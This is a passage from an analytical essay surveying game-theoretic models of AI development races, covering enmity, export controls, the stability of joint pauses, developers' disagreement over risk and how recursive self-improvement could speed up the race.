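If the laggard gambles and the leader waits, the leader faces a 10 percent chance of disaster and a 10 percent chance of defeat. Deploying the weak version gives the leader an even chance of going first and perhaps ending the race before the laggard acts. This cuts its chance of defeat to 9 percent and the total chance of disaster to 9.9 percent, including the danger from its own attempt. The leader therefore deploys technology it would otherwise have held back.

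The strong version would guarantee that the leader goes first, but here it adds too much danger. When enmity is very high, leaders in the model sometimes use it anyway. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe compare this with a preventive attack, in which a state strikes because it expects its position to get worse. The leader is partly motivated by wanting to stop the laggard from causing a disaster, so the motive is weaker if a disaster would harm only the state responsible.

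In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by contrast, the leader creates all the danger, because the hazard depends only on the most capable AI. In the equilibrium that supports pacing, a follower always races until it catches up, and its racing does no harm before then. If safety research is close behind, the leader may slow down to let the follower draw level, after which both can pace. If safety research is far behind, the leader races on because waiting would take too long. Fudenberg and Koh note that the follower also has reason to hurry because the leader becomes less willing to wait the longer catching up takes. Which racer is more dangerous therefore depends partly on whether a weaker developer's AI can cause a disaster.

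### Why a follower in a patent race gives up

In models of patent races, a large gap often discourages the follower. A firm with a 10 percent chance of winning a patent worth 100 will drop out once continuing its research costs more than 10. *Safety Not Guaranteed* cites this result from Scotchmer and Green (1990) and from Bimpikis and colleagues (2019). Emery-Xu and colleagues apply it to states, which may concede the prize when they learn they are far behind, and so lower the risk.

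In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, unlike in a patent race, knowledge grows at no cost, so the laggard saves nothing by giving up. It holds back only when its attempt is too likely to cause a disaster and too unlikely to win. Both kinds of model predict that a laggard hopelessly far behind poses little danger. But if the gap is slightly smaller, a patent racer only spends more money, whereas a state may risk a disaster that harms everyone.

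Risk can rise and then fall as a weak laggard catches up. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe expect that if a laggard could also drop out for good, corner-cutting would peak around the point where the laggard was about to quit. Human players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind.

### What enmity can stand for

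Enmity, which decides whether a laggard gambles, can represent different things for companies and states. For a company, it could be the profit lost to a successful rival, as a share of what the company would lose in a disaster. A firm that would go bankrupt in either case has an enmity close to 1, even if it bears its rival no ill will. For a state, enmity could reflect fear of military domination or of living under a rival's ideology. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe describe it as a measure of how desperate a state is to win, and suggest that Britain would be unlikely to give up safety to beat the United States to a new weapon, while Russia might.

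*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* combines hostility, the benefits that spill over to the loser, and the speed at which victory brings military power into one variable, the winner's advantage, so different causes can produce the same value. Better diplomatic relations might reduce hostility but would not change how quickly AI could be turned into weapons.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's payoff purely in terms of security, as its own capability minus ψ times its rival's. The coefficient ψ measures how threatening the rival's progress is, but it cannot replace e in the laggard's calculation because it does not measure how bad defeat would be compared with a disaster.

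Enmity can therefore change even if relations between the rivals do not. Suppose a government puts the loss from defeat at 30 and the loss from a disaster at 50. Its enmity is 30/50, or 0.6, and it would gamble if it were the laggard in the example. If it raised its estimate of the loss from a disaster to 100, its enmity would fall to 0.3 and it would wait. Enmity also excludes distrust of the rival's competence, which belongs in the probability of disaster.

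One could measure enmity by asking decision-makers to choose between certain defeat and a gamble that brings either victory or disaster. The highest risk of disaster they would accept equals their enmity, because a gamble with risk r has an expected loss of r, defeat means a loss of e, and they are indifferent when the two are equal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to lag behind a rival. If the risky path always led to either victory or disaster, this would put enmity at 0.1 or more, still far below 0.52. But to frighten a rival, governments might exaggerate how much risk they would take. Past disputes between states are another possible measure, though they show hostility better than they show how bad it would be to lose a technology race.

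### Do export controls make a race safer?

Governments use export controls on advanced chips to keep a rival behind. In these models, such a policy can raise or lower the risk, depending on how it affects the laggard.

Suppose a laggard is certain to lose if it waits, while an attempt has a 10 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. It gambles if its enmity is above 0.5, so a laggard with an enmity of 0.6 gambles. If controls halve its chance of winning but leave the danger unchanged, the threshold rises to 0.67 and it waits. But if the controls also raise its enmity to 0.7, it still gambles. Controls that only delay its learning can be worse than none, because they prolong the period in which it is capable enough to gamble but not yet knowledgeable enough to be careful.

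A wider gap can also make a joint pause harder to reach. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states that each either pause or race. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster. A state pauses only if the disaster would be bad enough relative to the value of a safe victory. With the largest winner's advantage and little technological uncertainty, the paper's formulas give the following thresholds.

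| State | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equals | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Leader with an 80% chance of winning | 0.04 | 2.9 |
| Laggard with a 20% chance of winning | 3.1 | 14.8 |

If a disaster is three times as bad as a victory is good, two equal states can sustain a joint pause, though they could also end up racing. With the wider gap, the leader always pauses and the laggard always races. The laggard then wins 53 percent of the time, and the overall risk of disaster is about 8 percent.

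*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds more benefit from widening a lead. In its model, the follower starts six months behind and gets about four fifths of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. This source of progress fades as the gap closes, so the follower would take 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. The leader can pause for that time and continue its safety research.

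| Policy | Time to catch up | Risk with a 12-month pause | Risk with the longest pause that keeps the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 29% | 29% |
| Halve the growth of the follower's research capacity | 13.3 months | 28% | 24% |
| Cut the follower's own research speed by a quarter | 13.5 months | 28% | 24% |
| Halve the spread of ideas from the leader | 14.9 months | 25% | 18% |

The first two policies in the table represent restrictions on hardware, and the last represents better security for research secrets. Most of the gain comes from using the extra time for a longer pause. If both sides race at full speed throughout, the risk is 80 percent.

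A leader can also slow down in a way that wastes its lead. In one of Gan's examples, the leader caps the monthly risk from its AI, which slows its progress mainly late in the race. If only the leader's AI is counted, the cap reduces the chance of a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent. But it also lets the follower catch up when AI is already highly capable, and the global risk rises from 80 to 97 percent.

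These percentages come from a scenario with a very high baseline risk, and Gan does not present them as forecasts. The follower also races at full speed in every case and never becomes more reckless when controls slow it down, so the table omits the reaction that makes widening the gap dangerous in *Safety Not Guaranteed*.

A government considering export controls would therefore need to know whether its rival is already capable enough to gamble, and whether its own developers would use a longer lead to take more care. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe warn against adopting either widening or narrowing the gap as a general goal, and suggest that lowering enmity may work better. *The IAEA Solution* examines another option, a pact in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

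## Would rivals who fear catastrophe still race?

Critics of a joint pause often argue that it could not last, because each side would do better by racing whatever the other did. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that an arms-control agreement on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in nearly every field) would be extremely unstable, because each side would be too tempted to break out of it and too afraid that the other would. Hunter Ash argued on social media in 2026 that deterrence fails unless rivals put the chance of disaster well above 50 percent. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post that quotes both, disputes the claim that racing is always the better choice, and several formal models also contradict it.

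### When a joint pause is stable

A small game shows what the claim depends on. Two equally capable rivals each choose to pause or to race. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the loser, where e is enmity, and a disaster is worth −C to each. If only one races, it always wins. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. Only a winner that raced can cause a disaster, which it does with probability p. The table gives one rival's expected payoff.

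| | Other rival pauses | Other rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 1 − e/2 | (1 − p)(1 − e) − pC |
| **Race** | 1 − p(1 + C) | (1 − p)(1 − e/2) − pC |

If the other rival pauses, pausing is at least as good as racing when

p(1 + C) ≥ e/2.

With e = 1 and p = 15 percent, the game is a trust game if C is at least 2.33 and, as the critics argue, a prisoner's dilemma if C is smaller. Even in the trust game, a player whose rival races gains (1 − p)e/2 by racing instead of pausing, however bad a disaster would be.

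The threshold is Ash's figure of 50 percent when e is 1 and C is 0, so that a disaster is no worse than defeat. It falls to 10 percent if C is 4 and to 1 percent if C is 49.

Even a stable pause requires trust. With e = 1 and p = 15 percent, a rival should pause only if it believes the probability that the other will pause is at least 0.85/[0.15(1 + 2C)]. This threshold is 81 percent if C is 3 and 27 percent if C is 10. If C is only just above 2.33, each rival would have to be almost certain that the other will pause.

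### What a pause is worth

In this game, the rivals finish their AI even after a joint pause, and each has an even chance of winning. A pause might instead mean that nobody builds the technology. If such a pause is worth v to each side, it is stable when

p(1 + C) ≥ 1 − v.

With p at 5 percent, C must be at least 9 if v is 0.5, but only 1 if v is 0.9. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* values a pause midway between victory and defeat, so v is 0.5. Nobody wins during such a pause, so neither side has a reason to break it first for fear of losing. In the game above, by contrast, a side that pauses still faces an even chance of defeat, so greater enmity makes a pause harder to sustain.

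Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that racing is extremely dangerous and that states should value a pause highly. They base this on two assumptions that advocates of racing make: that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are well-informed and rational and put their own survival first.

A nuclear-armed rival would see a project to build superintelligence as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the AI was finished. It would have less reason to attack if it couldn't detect the project, didn't understand its importance or expected to win the race itself. If the project survived, its developers might lose control of the AI. Rivals could keep pace with gradual progress, so only a very sudden jump in capability could give a decisive advantage, and the risk of losing control is greatest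 during such a jump. Even a controlled superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it overwhelming power over their own country. Winning could therefore destroy the liberal democracy that the United States had entered the race to protect.

A state that wants only to survive gains no more from victory than from a reliable joint pause, so its v is 1 and any chance of disaster makes the pause stable. But such a state may still race if it doubts its rival. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, which it considers equally bad. It therefore goes ahead. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one to below 10 percent would reverse the decision.

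The argument's main weakness is that governments may want more than survival. Katzke and Futerman themselves quote Amodei's 2024 call for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A government with that aim would prefer victory to a joint pause.

Their claim that a pause could work even if the checks on it were far from perfect also depends on the payoffs. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A state should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than one-ninth (about 11 percent) likely to do the same, a much lower threshold than the 81 percent in the earlier example.

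The assumption that the winner gains a decisive advantage may also be wrong. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. If he is right, states have less to gain from winning and less reason to attack a rival that races. But even an unfounded fear of losing their deterrent could make states quick to strike in a crisis.

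### Four outcomes for two states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Edward Roussel and colleagues (May 2026), adds luck and unequal capabilities to this kind of game. The winner's advantage corresponds to e, and the model sets p at 15 percent. The game above is the special case with equal states and technological uncertainty close to zero.

The paper describes this uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in its formulas one of the states always wins, so the variable measures luck. Luck makes racing less attractive. At the paper's low setting of 0.1, a state that races alone beats an equal rival 82 percent of the time, and a joint pause is stable once C reaches 1.6 instead of 2.33.

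The table shows when each of the four possible outcomes occurs, according to the paper's formulas, with the largest winner's advantage and uncertainty at 0.1. The leader in the last column would win 90 percent of races in which both states made the same choice.

| Outcome | Two equal states | Leader and laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.0 |
| Both pause or both race (trust game) | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
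| Only the laggard races | Never | C from 1.0 to 3.7 |
| Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.7 |

The leader can reasonably pause alone because it still wins about two races in three, and those wins carry no risk of disaster. Once C passes 3.7, the laggard also prefers to pause, and the two states don't need to trust each other. Evenly matched states need to trust each other over a much wider range of C.

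A joint pause is easier to sustain when luck plays a larger role or the winner's advantage is smaller. If uncertainty rises from 0.1 to 0.2, equal states can sustain a pause once C reaches 0.8. Cutting the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 has about the same effect.

Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of disaster, a figure they chose from within the range of expert survey estimates. In a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe such as permanent loss of human control. Median forecasts of human extinction were often around 5 percent, while in an earlier survey, the estimated risk of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31 percent.

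These surveys measure the total risk from AI, but a state deciding whether to race needs to know how much risk racing would add. The model assumes that a pause removes all danger. If AI developed after a pause still had a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, C in the simple game would have to reach 3.75 instead of 2.33.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see a disaster as costly, which would bring a joint pause closer. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month halt, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park later that year. But that cost, C, is measured relative to the value of victory, which governments may also rate more highly than before. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes President Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

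### When states choose again and again

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find a similar dividing line in a model for the research organisation RAND. Two countries each develop AGI at a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed gets A and the second gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

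(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and a trust game if c is larger than the left-hand side. Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. Accelerating alone then gains a country 24, so a cost of 20 produces a prisoner's dilemma and a cost of 30 a trust game.

The report's title describes only one of its two cases. In both cases, a country does better to accelerate if its rival does, because it suffers the full harm either way and may at least come first by accelerating.

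Abraham and colleagues also study countries that invest round after round, with a fixed chance r that AGI arrives in each round. Until then, they earn money from ordinary AI. If the countries must choose one pace and keep to it, joint restraint is stable when

[r/(1 − r)] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < G,

where G is how much more a country earns per round at the normal pace than by accelerating alone.

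If c is 20 and G is 1, restraint is stable while r, the chance that AGI arrives in any given round, is below 20 percent, and fails when r is higher. If c is 30 but acceleration earns 1 more per round, so that G is −1, restraint is stable only when r is above about 14 percent. When AGI is distant, the extra earnings from speed outweigh the fear of a disaster that probably won't happen for many rounds.

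Countries that can change pace could also threaten to accelerate permanently if their rival accelerates. This threat works best when AGI is unlikely in any one round and both countries do better by going slowly. It is weaker near the end of the race, when a country that accelerates may reach AGI before its rival can punish it.

Root, also writing for RAND, finds that accumulating existential risk could create conditions for cooperation. Abraham and colleagues stress that cooperation also requires each country to know that its rival sees the shared danger, and to have some way to check what the rival is doing.

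### Why a shared loss might not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a revision of a draft from December 2025, reaches almost the opposite conclusion. Tan's developers are already close to deploying AGI, and each must decide whether to go first. AGI is worth V to the leader and nothing to the follower. Deployment costs I and is safe with probability π. If it goes wrong, both developers lose D. The expected payoffs are

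leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from a disaster is the same on both lines, so it drops out of the comparison. Leading is better whenever πV exceeds I, however large D is. Tan calls this the *cancellation effect*.

Suppose that V is 100, I is 10, D is 1,000 and π is 0.85. The leader expects to lose 75 and the follower 150, so each developer prefers to lead even though deployment has a negative expected value. If D were 10,000, the leader would expect to lose 1,425 and the follower 1,500, so leading would still be better by 75.

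With D at 1,000, a developer in this race deploys once V passes about 12, but deployment has a positive expected value only when V is above 188. Tan calls the range between these figures the *suicide region*. A larger D widens it by raising only the upper figure. Even 188 is too low for the two developers combined, because it leaves out the rival's loss. Counting both losses raises the figure to 365.

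Tan contrasts the AGI race with nuclear deterrence. A country that doesn't launch its missiles can expect to survive as long as its rival doesn't launch either, so the prospect of destruction only discourages launching. In Tan's AGI race, waiting gives no protection, because the rival will deploy and may cause the same disaster.

Tan also doubts that lesser disasters, often called *warning shots*, would slow the race. An AI accident that damaged power grids might persuade developers that D was larger than they thought. But D doesn't affect who wants to deploy first, so they would keep racing unless the accident led governments to change the payoffs. In the simple game with a 15 percent risk, by contrast, an accident that raised C from 2 to 3 would make a joint pause stable.

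The two results differ mainly because Tan assumes the rival will deploy. The simple game gives the same answer when the other side races, since C drops out of that comparison as well. It gives a different answer when the other side pauses, because racing would then create a danger that would not otherwise exist. Tan doesn't calculate the value of both developers continuing to wait. In the example, even a payoff of zero from waiting would be better than an expected loss of 75.

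Tan's model also differs from the one by Roussel and colleagues in the role of luck. Tan's follower cannot reduce the danger at all. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses while an equal rival races still wins 18 percent of the time at the low uncertainty setting, which cuts the risk of disaster from 15 to about 12 percent. If C is large enough, this small gain in safety is worth a lower chance of victory.

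Tan's assumption fits a developer that knows its rival is about to deploy, but it doesn't fit every race already under way. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh show that firms already racing may stop together if each can see the other stop. Fear of a shared disaster can therefore sustain a pause while rivals expect each other to hold back, but it restrains them much less once they no longer expect that.

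### Rivals who disagree about the danger

Most of these models assume that rivals agree on the risk. Suppose e is 1 and C is 3, which puts the threshold for a stable pause at p = 12.5 percent. An optimist believes racing carries a 5 percent risk, and a pessimist believes it carries a 25 percent risk. Each rival's expected payoffs, based on its own belief, are as follows.

| | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone |
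|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist (5%) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.33 | −0.15 |
| Pessimist (25%) | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.38 | −0.75 |

If each expects the other to pause, the optimist races and the pessimist pauses. But a pessimist that knows it faces an optimist will race too, because it prefers a joint race to pausing alone. The optimist's willingness to race therefore leads both to race, although both would prefer a joint pause to racing together. This can happen even if the pessimist believes its rival is rational.

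The outcome changes if the optimist has to move first and the pessimist can respond without falling behind. The optimist then knows that racing will lead to a joint race, worth 0.33 to it, and that pausing will lead to a joint pause, worth 0.50, so it pauses. If the pessimist instead moves first and commits to a pause, the optimist races. A cautious developer therefore does better to pause only if its rival does.

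Developers' public estimates of the danger are vague. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Amodei and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, have both put the risk at 10 percent or more. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said only that it is "not zero", and Hassabis that it is "probably non-negligible". The post concludes that, on the executives' own estimates, cooperation with China should be possible in game-theoretic terms.

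That conclusion is premature. With e at 1 and a risk of 10 percent, a joint pause requires C to be at least 4, even if pausing removes all of the danger. If pausing only reduced the risk from 10 to 8 percent, C would have to be at least 22. The quoted remarks include no figure for the risk that racing adds, or for how much worse a disaster would be than defeat. A commenter on the post also pointed out that a leader might see fast progress as a chance to escape ageing and death, which would make victory more valuable and C smaller.

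Rivals can also disagree about who is more careful. In an extension of Tan's model, each developer believes that its own AGI is safer than its rival's. The expected loss from disaster then no longer cancels out, and it pushes both developers towards deployment. Leading is better than following by

π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival).

Tan calls the last term the *saviour premium*. If V is 100, I is 10 and D is 1,000, and a developer thinks its own AGI has a 90 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has 80 percent, its expected payoff is 180 higher if it deploys first than if it follows. The premium accounts for 100 of that. The developer would deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing to it, because it would expect to lose 110 by doing so and 200 by following. The developers most afraid of a disaster therefore have the strongest motive to deploy first. Both rivals can reason this way,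 although at most one can be right that its own AGI is safer. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Altman and Musk.

### How one mistake can set the pace

Rivalry isn't necessary for the most optimistic developer to cause a disaster. Suppose that five developers each have an unsafe system, and that all of them would hold it back if they knew. Each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them deploys is

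1 − 0.9⁵,

or about 41 percent. With ten developers it is 65 percent. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the *unilateralist's curse* in 2016: when any member of a group can act alone, the decision falls to whoever is most favourable to acting, and that member is often the one who has made a mistake.

The curse is weaker if developers make the same mistakes. If all five relied on a single faulty test, they would all be wrong at once, and the chance of deployment would stay at 10 percent. Sharing evidence could also weaken the curse by exposing a mistake before anyone acted on it. Competition makes the curse worse, because a developer that saw a rival deploy by mistake might deploy too, even if it had judged its own system correctly.

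A vote would help if the developers accepted the result. If deployment needed the agreement of three of the five, fewer than 1 percent of unsafe systems would be deployed. Giving every developer a veto would cut this to one in 100,000. But if each developer also had a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a safe system dangerous, the group would block 41 percent of safe systems.

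## How does rapid self-improvement of AI change the race?

AI companies use their models to write code, run experiments and look for better training methods. If better AI makes this research faster, each advance helps to produce the next. Many writers call this feedback *recursive self-improvement*. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI, points out that some people use the term for any such feedback and others only for feedback that makes progress accelerate or needs no human researchers.

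### Will a small lead grow?

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sets out the argument that once AI does the research, the lab with the best AI also has the best researchers, so its lead grows faster and faster until nobody can catch up. Being first would then be worth much more than in a market where customers can switch to the next good model. There would also be less time for safety work. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites an estimate, based on interviews with AI researchers, that progress could become 2 to 20 times as fast. At 10 times the speed, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks, and tests and precautions would have to fit into that time.

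But rivals could stay close. The leader is the first to run out of easy improvements, and it may lack the chips to exploit what it finds. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues write in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that some algorithms may help only with more training compute than a lab yet has. Rivals can also copy the leader. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026, notes that Chinese companies can train their models on the outputs of American ones or steal the models themselves. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar point about theft and cyberattacks, though it accepts that AI might help the leader defend itself.

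Copying can also strengthen the feedback. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes each lab by how much its progress speeds up its own research and how much that progress helps other labs. Suppose, for illustration, that progress accelerates by itself once the feedback strength reaches 1, and that each of two labs has an internal feedback of 0.8. If each also gains 0.3 from the other's advances, the combined strength is 1.1, so together they could sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone.

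### A race through the takeoff period

Gan builds the feedback into a race among three equal labs. A capability index, F, runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period, when AI can automate AI engineering, to 1 at its end. Each lab divides its compute among customers, safety research and capability research. Safety receives 5 percent, and the lab chooses the share x for capability research. Capability then grows at the rate

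dF/dt = θ × 10^F × √(xK),

where K is the lab's compute, which doubles every six months, and θ is a constant. The term 10^F is the feedback: the same compute produces progress ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff period as at the start. The square root represents diminishing returns, since a lab needs four times the research compute to double its pace.

In this equation, a lead can grow in capability while shrinking in time. Suppose two labs have equal compute and spend half of it on capability research, but one starts the takeoff period a month earlier. Its lead on the index grows from about 0.01 at the end of that month to 0.11 when it finishes. The other lab finishes only about 11 days later, because by then both have more compute and can make the remaining progress faster. The larger capability lead is decisive only if the leader can use it to stop its rival within those 11 days.

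The hazard rate for a catastrophe is

[h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

Here h is the monthly danger from using AI, the k term is the danger from advancing it, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the 5 percent share adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the danger at every later capability level by almost two thirds. At full speed, the second half of the index takes only the last three of 18 months but accounts for three quarters of the total hazard.

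Slowing down gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also adds months of exposure at each level. With Gan's numbers, the first effect is larger. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add danger, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down.

### The contest and the shared hazard

Gan compares the three regimes by the value of a month, V, the cumulative hazard that one more month of delay would remove. A rise in hazard of 1 percent lowers each lab's expected payoff by about 1 percent.

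Each lab creates a third of the industry's hazard, so a lab that delays alone removes only V/3. The delay costs it 0.25 percent of its payoff because its rewards arrive later, and another 2.5 percent because it is less likely to win the prize. It therefore slows down only if V is above about 8.3 percent. Under a common rule all three labs delay together, which removes the whole of V and leaves their chances of winning unchanged. Delay is then worthwhile whenever V is above 0.25 percent. In general, a racing lab accepts delay when

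V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, π the prize's share of the industry's final value and κ the sensitivity of the contest to arrival dates. Under a common rule the condition is V ≥ r.

| | Delay pays if V is at least | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
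| Race, but each lab bears all the hazard from its own research | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No prize for speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The contest and the shared hazard together account for the 69-point difference in risk between the first row and the last. Removing the contest first cuts the risk by 63 points, or 91 percent of the gap, leaving little attributable to the shared hazard. If each lab first has to bear all the hazard it creates, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A lab that bears a third of the hazard from its speed gives three times as much weight to every private gain from speed, including a better chance of the prize, as a lab that bears all of it. Averaged over both orders, the contest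 accounts for about 65 percent of the gap.

The common rule comes close to a pause, but its research share is less strict than it looks, because compute that doubles every six months grows about 2,900-fold over 69 months. By the end, 0.06 percent of a lab's compute is more than its entire supply at the start. If the rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best common share would be 7.7 percent, and the risk would still be 47 percent.

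Requiring more safety work does not replace a limit on speed. If every lab had to devote 25 percent of its compute to safety, the risk under a common rule would fall to 4.1 percent. But racing labs would respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent of compute, and their risk would be about 54 percent. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House Accord of September 2026, which audits safety but doesn't limit speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

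### More labs, open publication and restraint by one lab

With two labs, each devotes 11 percent of its compute to capability research and the risk is 53 percent. With three, these figures rise to 50 and 75 percent. With four, each lab devotes all the compute it doesn't use for safety to capability research, and the risk reaches 81 percent. In Gan's model, each additional lab brings its own compute, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool. Gan also assumes that an extra lab adds no hazard unless it changes how fast the labs go. If each lab instead adds a fixed hazard of its own, labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in Gan's examples with up to five labs.

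Open publication has the opposite effect. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also advance everyone's AI and raise everyone's hazard, so a lab would weigh the whole danger against its own gain. In the model, labs then voluntarily slow to the pace of the common rule.

Gan calls this an ideal case, because real releases come late and leave out private research, and foreign rivals can read them too. It also depends on the assumption that the shared frontier advances according to the labs' *average* research share, so three labs that pool their work progress no faster than one working alone. If pooling avoided duplicated effort or combined complementary ideas, publication could speed up AI as well as weaken the contest.

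Restraint by a single lab reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If one of the three labs drops to 0.06 percent while the other two remain free to choose, the other two slow only from 50 to 35 percent. They slow because each now has almost an even chance of the prize and gains a little less from a further head start. The risk falls to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as under a common rule.

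### Where the numbers come from

Gan takes the 18-month takeoff, the 75 percent risk and the number of companies from the AI Futures Project. Gan also bases the effect of safety research on the project's figures, setting it so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40 percent. The AI Futures Project offered these numbers "for the sake of example", and its 40 percent figure described a system of government risk limits, not a pause.

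The racing speed is also an assumption. Gan chooses κ so that racing labs put exactly 50 percent of their compute into capability research. The model therefore calculates how strong the contest must be for labs to race at that speed, rather than predicting the speed itself. The contest's large role is partly a result of this choice.

The result also weakens if AI is less dangerous. When a full-speed takeoff carries a 25 percent risk, the contest explains 69 percent of the gap if it is the first factor removed, and 44 percent on average. When the risk is below about 11.8 percent, no value of κ produces the assumed speed, because discounting and the shared hazard alone push labs beyond it. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the danger are 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so they may understate the relevant risk, but in the model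 a lab that believed them would exceed the assumed speed even without a prize for winning.

The calibration also fails for takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, when self-improvement is fastest. The same 75 percent risk is spread over fewer months, so each month of exposure is more dangerous and slowing down gains less. With a nine-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals spent 50 percent on capability research would do better either to slow almost to zero or to race at full speed. The calibration also has no solution at 50 percent if a 12-month pause leaves the risk above about 49 percent, or if more than about 79 percent of the hazard comes from having AI in use.

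Gan therefore also keeps κ at its original value and lets the racing speed change.

| Full-speed takeoff | Capability research in a race | Risk in a race | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 95% | 77% | 10% |
| 12 months | 95% | 79% | 8% |
| 18 months | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 24 months | 37% | 70% | 5% |
| 36 months | 33% | 66% | 4% |

Faster self-improvement makes labs race harder in this model, even though the prize stays the same. A larger prize would make them race harder still. In the 18-month case, raising the prize from half to three quarters of the industry's final value increases the share of compute that labs spend on capability research from 50 to 95 percent.

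### How strong is the feedback so far?

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would accelerate even if labs added no more people or chips. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Their condition is

(return to research) × (capability gained from better algorithms) × (research effort gained from capability) > 1.

They put the first factor at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The second is about 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. The third factor must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point of capability must increase a lab's research effort by at least 15 percent.

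Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that recent models raise productivity by 9 percent for each additional point they score. In 2026, Anthropic engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. Studies in early 2025, when Anthropic's models scored about 16 points lower, had found no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gain, but also that the gain per point is rising. In a note on the paper, METR describes the calibration as "very loose" and says that a substantial acceleration cannot be ruled out.

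Other estimates vary widely. Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output, based on an eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's staff merge each day. That inference assumes that the new code is as good and concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it.

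The most direct evidence is METR's 11-week study of Anthropic's internal data, published on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on its version of the Epoch index (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reported that METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. However, the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR warned that it may exaggerate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

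This is strong evidence that the feedback exists, and it makes Naam's estimate look too low. But it doesn't show that progress would keep accelerating by itself, because labs are still adding people and chips. OpenAI, for example, said in July that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

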